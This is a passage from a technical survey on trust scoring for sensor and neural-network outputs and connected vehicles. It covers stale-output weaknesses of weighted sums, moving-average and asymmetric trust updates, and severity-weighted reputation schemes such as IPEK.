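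Outputs that the edge computer accepts skip this check, which is the comparison most likely to expose a network that is wrong but reports high confidence, little noise and little drift. Sending a random sample of accepted outputs to the fog layer would help detect such networks.

### Results on simulated outputs

Hariri and Fischer tested the design on simulated outputs, which they corrupted with noise, drift and delay. The trust manager received imperfect estimates of the noise and drift, not the true values. Over 20 random seeds, the results were:

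| | Accept everything | Full trust score |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acceptance | about 61.5% | about 5.0% |
| Mean absolute error of accepted outputs | 0.504 | 0.242 |

Unsafe acceptance is the share of all outputs that are both bad and accepted. The baseline accepts everything, so 61.5% of the simulated outputs must have been bad. With the trust score, the edge computer accepted about one in twelve of those. The proportion of accepted outputs that are bad also depends on coverage, the share of all outputs that are accepted. At 5.0% unsafe acceptance, one accepted output in ten would be bad if the edge computer accepted half of all outputs, and one in four would be bad if it accepted a fifth.

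Hariri and Fischer also compared the risk-coverage curves of the full score and of confidence alone. The full score had lower error at every coverage level that both methods reached. This is the more important result, because the gain can't come from accepting fewer outputs.

The simulation gave the full score an advantage, though, because noise, drift and delay caused the errors and the score contains a term for each. Confidence depended mostly on a separate quality variable and only slightly on noise and drift. In a real chemical network, contamination that none of the four terms measures might cause errors. Hariri and Fischer list tests on real physical networks as future work.

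Removing freshness from the score caused the edge computer to keep accepting bad outputs even at long delays, because confidence, noise and drift do not indicate age. Removing drift from the score had a similar effect with badly drifted networks.

The fusion formula had the lowest average error of seven methods, but it only slightly outperformed other methods that accounted for noise, including weighting by noise alone. Hariri and Fischer attribute the fog layer's value mainly to combining the compatibility and disagreement checks with fusion. The edge layer's work takes only about 2 microseconds per output.

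### A stale output that scores 0.75

A weighted sum lets high scores on some factors offset a very low score on another. Suppose an output has perfect confidence, no noise and no drift, but is a day old on a task where τ is five seconds. Its freshness is practically zero, so its score is 0.25 × (1 + 1 + 1 + 0) = 0.75, and the edge computer accepts it.

Perfect values are rare, but an output can pass without them. With 0.95 on the other three terms, an output is accepted at a freshness of 0.2, when it is eight seconds old. A network whose drift reaches or far exceeds the largest tolerable gap gets zero for that term but can still reach 0.75, so the score does not enforce that limit. Lowering the weight of freshness to 0.1 makes stale outputs easier to accept, because an output with zero freshness then needs an average of only 0.83 on the other terms.

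There are two common remedies. One is to multiply the four terms, so that a zero anywhere gives zero overall. The other is a hard limit, a minimum that each term has to meet separately. Here the minimum is 0.5:

| Confidence, lack of noise, lack of drift, freshness | Weighted sum | Product | Meets every limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85, 0.85, 0.85, 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.52 | Yes |
| 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.13 | Yes |
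| 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.17 | No |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0 | No |

Multiplying solves the extreme case, but it ranks a stale output (0.17) above the mediocre one (0.13). It also needs new thresholds, since even the good output in the top row scores only 0.52. Hard limits catch both stale outputs but can't distinguish the good output from the mediocre one. It is therefore best to apply hard limits first and use the weighted sum for the outputs that pass. The system can still forward an output that fails a limit to the fog layer instead of discarding it.

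The design already contains several rules of this kind, but none stops the edge computer from accepting a stale output. The missing-data rule is a hard limit at the edge, so the edge computer forwards an output without a timestamp, but it may accept one whose timestamp is a day old. The fog layer's time window and disagreement threshold are also hard limits, but they apply only to forwarded outputs. The fog layer's fusion weight multiplies R by 1/σ², so high confidence can't fully offset heavy noise. However, R is still a sum, and with equal weights a completely stale source can keep two thirds of the maximum R.

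CP²N² checks hard requirements first and ranks only the networks that pass, so a good score can't make up for a failed requirement. In tests, it rejected stale status data in all 189 requests. These checks cover the network's condition rather than the age of a returned output, but the edge layer could apply the same principle to freshness and drift.

### Trust records over time

A single score can't distinguish a bad moment from a failing device. Hariri and Fischer therefore keep a running record for each network:

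T̄(t) = λT̄(t − 1) + (1 − λ)T(t)

This is an exponential moving average, in which older scores count for less and less. If λ is 0.9, the record is 0.85 and the network's scores drop to 0.45, the record falls to 0.81 after one output, 0.69 after five and 0.59 after ten. The system requests recalibration when the record falls low enough or when too many low scores occur in a row. In the simulation, the system requested it after sustained degradation, as intended.

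The record contains trust scores but not whether the outputs were correct, so a network that is confidently wrong keeps a good record. The system also does not use the record to score the next output or to set the fusion weights.

Connected-vehicle systems go further because they can check a source's claims. Cars warn one another by radio of accidents and closures, and a car that later passes the place can see whether the warning was true. AlphaGalileo's *Do You Trust Me?* describes a proposal by Gil and co-authors in which robots and vehicles give each other's data a trust value from 0 to 1, partly by checking it against their own cameras, radar and GPS. Xu, Zhang and Liu (2025) report in *Enhancing Trust Management System for Connected Autonomous Vehicles Using Machine Learning Methods* that weighted sums are the most widely used traditional way to calculate such values, so the stale-output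 problem can arise there too.

### How fast trust should fall and recover

The simplest update rule counts all past successes and failures equally. *A General Trust Framework for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2021) uses subjective logic to apply this rule to platoons, which are lines of vehicles that drive close together and share their speed and spacing. Each vehicle compares its neighbours' reports with its own sensor readings. In simulated platoons of ten, attackers lost trust when they sent false data, but a vehicle with a good history lost it more slowly than a newcomer.

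Averaging over a source's whole record is reasonable if failures are random, but dangerous if something has just broken. *A Trust-based Pollution Attack Prevention Scheme in Peer-to-Peer Streaming Networks* (2014) notes that a source with a long good record has little reason to stay honest, because further failures barely lower its trust. A moving average reacts faster to failures but also restores trust faster. Salimitari, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2018), in *A Prospect Theoretic Approach for Trust Management in IoT Networks*, show that this helps an on-off attacker, who alternates between good and bad behaviour. They propose an asymmetric average, which reacts differently to improvement and decline.

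The table tracks one source through 98 correct outputs, then ten wrong ones, then ten more correct ones. Every rule starts at 0.5. The asymmetric rule weights wrong outputs at 0.5 and correct ones at 0.05.

| Update rule | After 98 right | After 10 wrong | After 10 more right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count everything | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Moving average, λ = 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.77 |
| Asymmetric average | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 |

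With a threshold of 0.75, counting never excludes the source, and the moving average readmits it after ten correct outputs. The asymmetric rule excludes it for longer, but the rule's value averages only 0.47 for a source that is wrong at random 10% of the time. That value is therefore useful only as an alarm, like the penalised opinion about the cone detector.

Some systems use fixed steps instead. In an experiment in *A trust management framework for vehicular ad hoc networks* (2024), each vehicle starts with a trust score of 0.9 and gains 0.08 for a single good announcement. Three false announcements lower the score by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 in turn, after which the system sets it to 0.05 and blocks the vehicle. Two good announcements are enough to offset the first penalty, but it would take seven to offset the third.

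Slow recovery of trust has a drawback even when it stops an attacker. *Day-to-Day Traffic Network Modeling under Route-Guidance Misinformation* (2026) simulates false route advice to connected vehicles. When trust fell 15 times as fast as it recovered, rather than at the same rate, an index of the attack's harm to traffic dropped from 1.078 to 1.012, but recovery took 88 days instead of 38. During that time, traffic may look normal while drivers still discount good advice, which matters if an accident means they need to take a detour. Milder misinformation didn't lower trust, because it stayed below the level at which users reacted.

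In *Learning to Trust Experience*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) argue that trust should change more slowly than the learner it regulates and should always be reversible. They also distinguish noisy feedback from consistently misleading feedback. In a physical neural network, noise requires more measurements, while a constant error requires recalibration.

Slow recovery makes sense for a vehicle that may again send deliberately false data, or for a network with a loose connection. It makes less sense after a successful recalibration, because the device no longer behaves as it did when the old record was built. With λ at 0.9, a record that had fallen to 0.45 would need 20 outputs scoring 0.85 to get back to 0.80. An engineer could instead run the recalibrated network on inputs with known answers and start a new record from the results.

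### Trust earned on easy cases

No update speed helps if the record mixes trivial and critical cases. Abasıkeleş-Turgut (2026), in *IPEK*, describes attackers who report potholes and light congestion correctly, build up trust, and then lie about an accident in a school zone. IPEK combines the severity of an event S_E with the importance of its location S_L:

CF = S_E + S_L − S_E × S_L

A pothole on a quiet road, with made-up values of 0.1 for both severity and location, gets 0.19. An accident with a severity of 0.8 at a location rated 0.5 gets 0.90. A higher value means a larger penalty for a false report, so trust grows slowly on trivial events and falls quickly on critical ones.

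In simulations with up to 25% attackers, IPEK wrongly flagged 0.9% to 15.5% of honest vehicles, depending on the attack. A standard reputation system based on counts flagged 7.8% to 49.7% of them, and TCEMD, a scheme that ignores a vehicle's past, flagged 26.0% to 41.4%.

 

IPEK took longer than the count-based system to detect attackers. It also relies on other vehicles' ratings and discounts raters who regularly depart from the consensus. When attackers coordinated false ratings as well as false reports, all three systems failed once about a third of the vehicles were attackers. The fog layer's median has a similar limit, because if most of the networks share a fault, the one correct network looks like the outlier.

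A learning component's record can mislead in the same way, without any intent to deceive. If a pedestrian detector is right in all 950 easy cases and in 25 of 50 hard ones, its overall accuracy is 97.5%, even though it is right in only half of the hard cases. Counting each hard case 20 times would lower the overall figure to 74%, which is too low for easy cases and still too high for hard ones.

If a vehicle lies about accidents, the system can lower a single trust value for all its reports, because its reports about potholes are hardly worth keeping either. If a detector works well only in daylight, its daylight outputs are still useful, so it is better to keep separate records for easy and hard conditions, as in CUBICS. Separate records help only if the system can recognise a hard case before it acts on the output.
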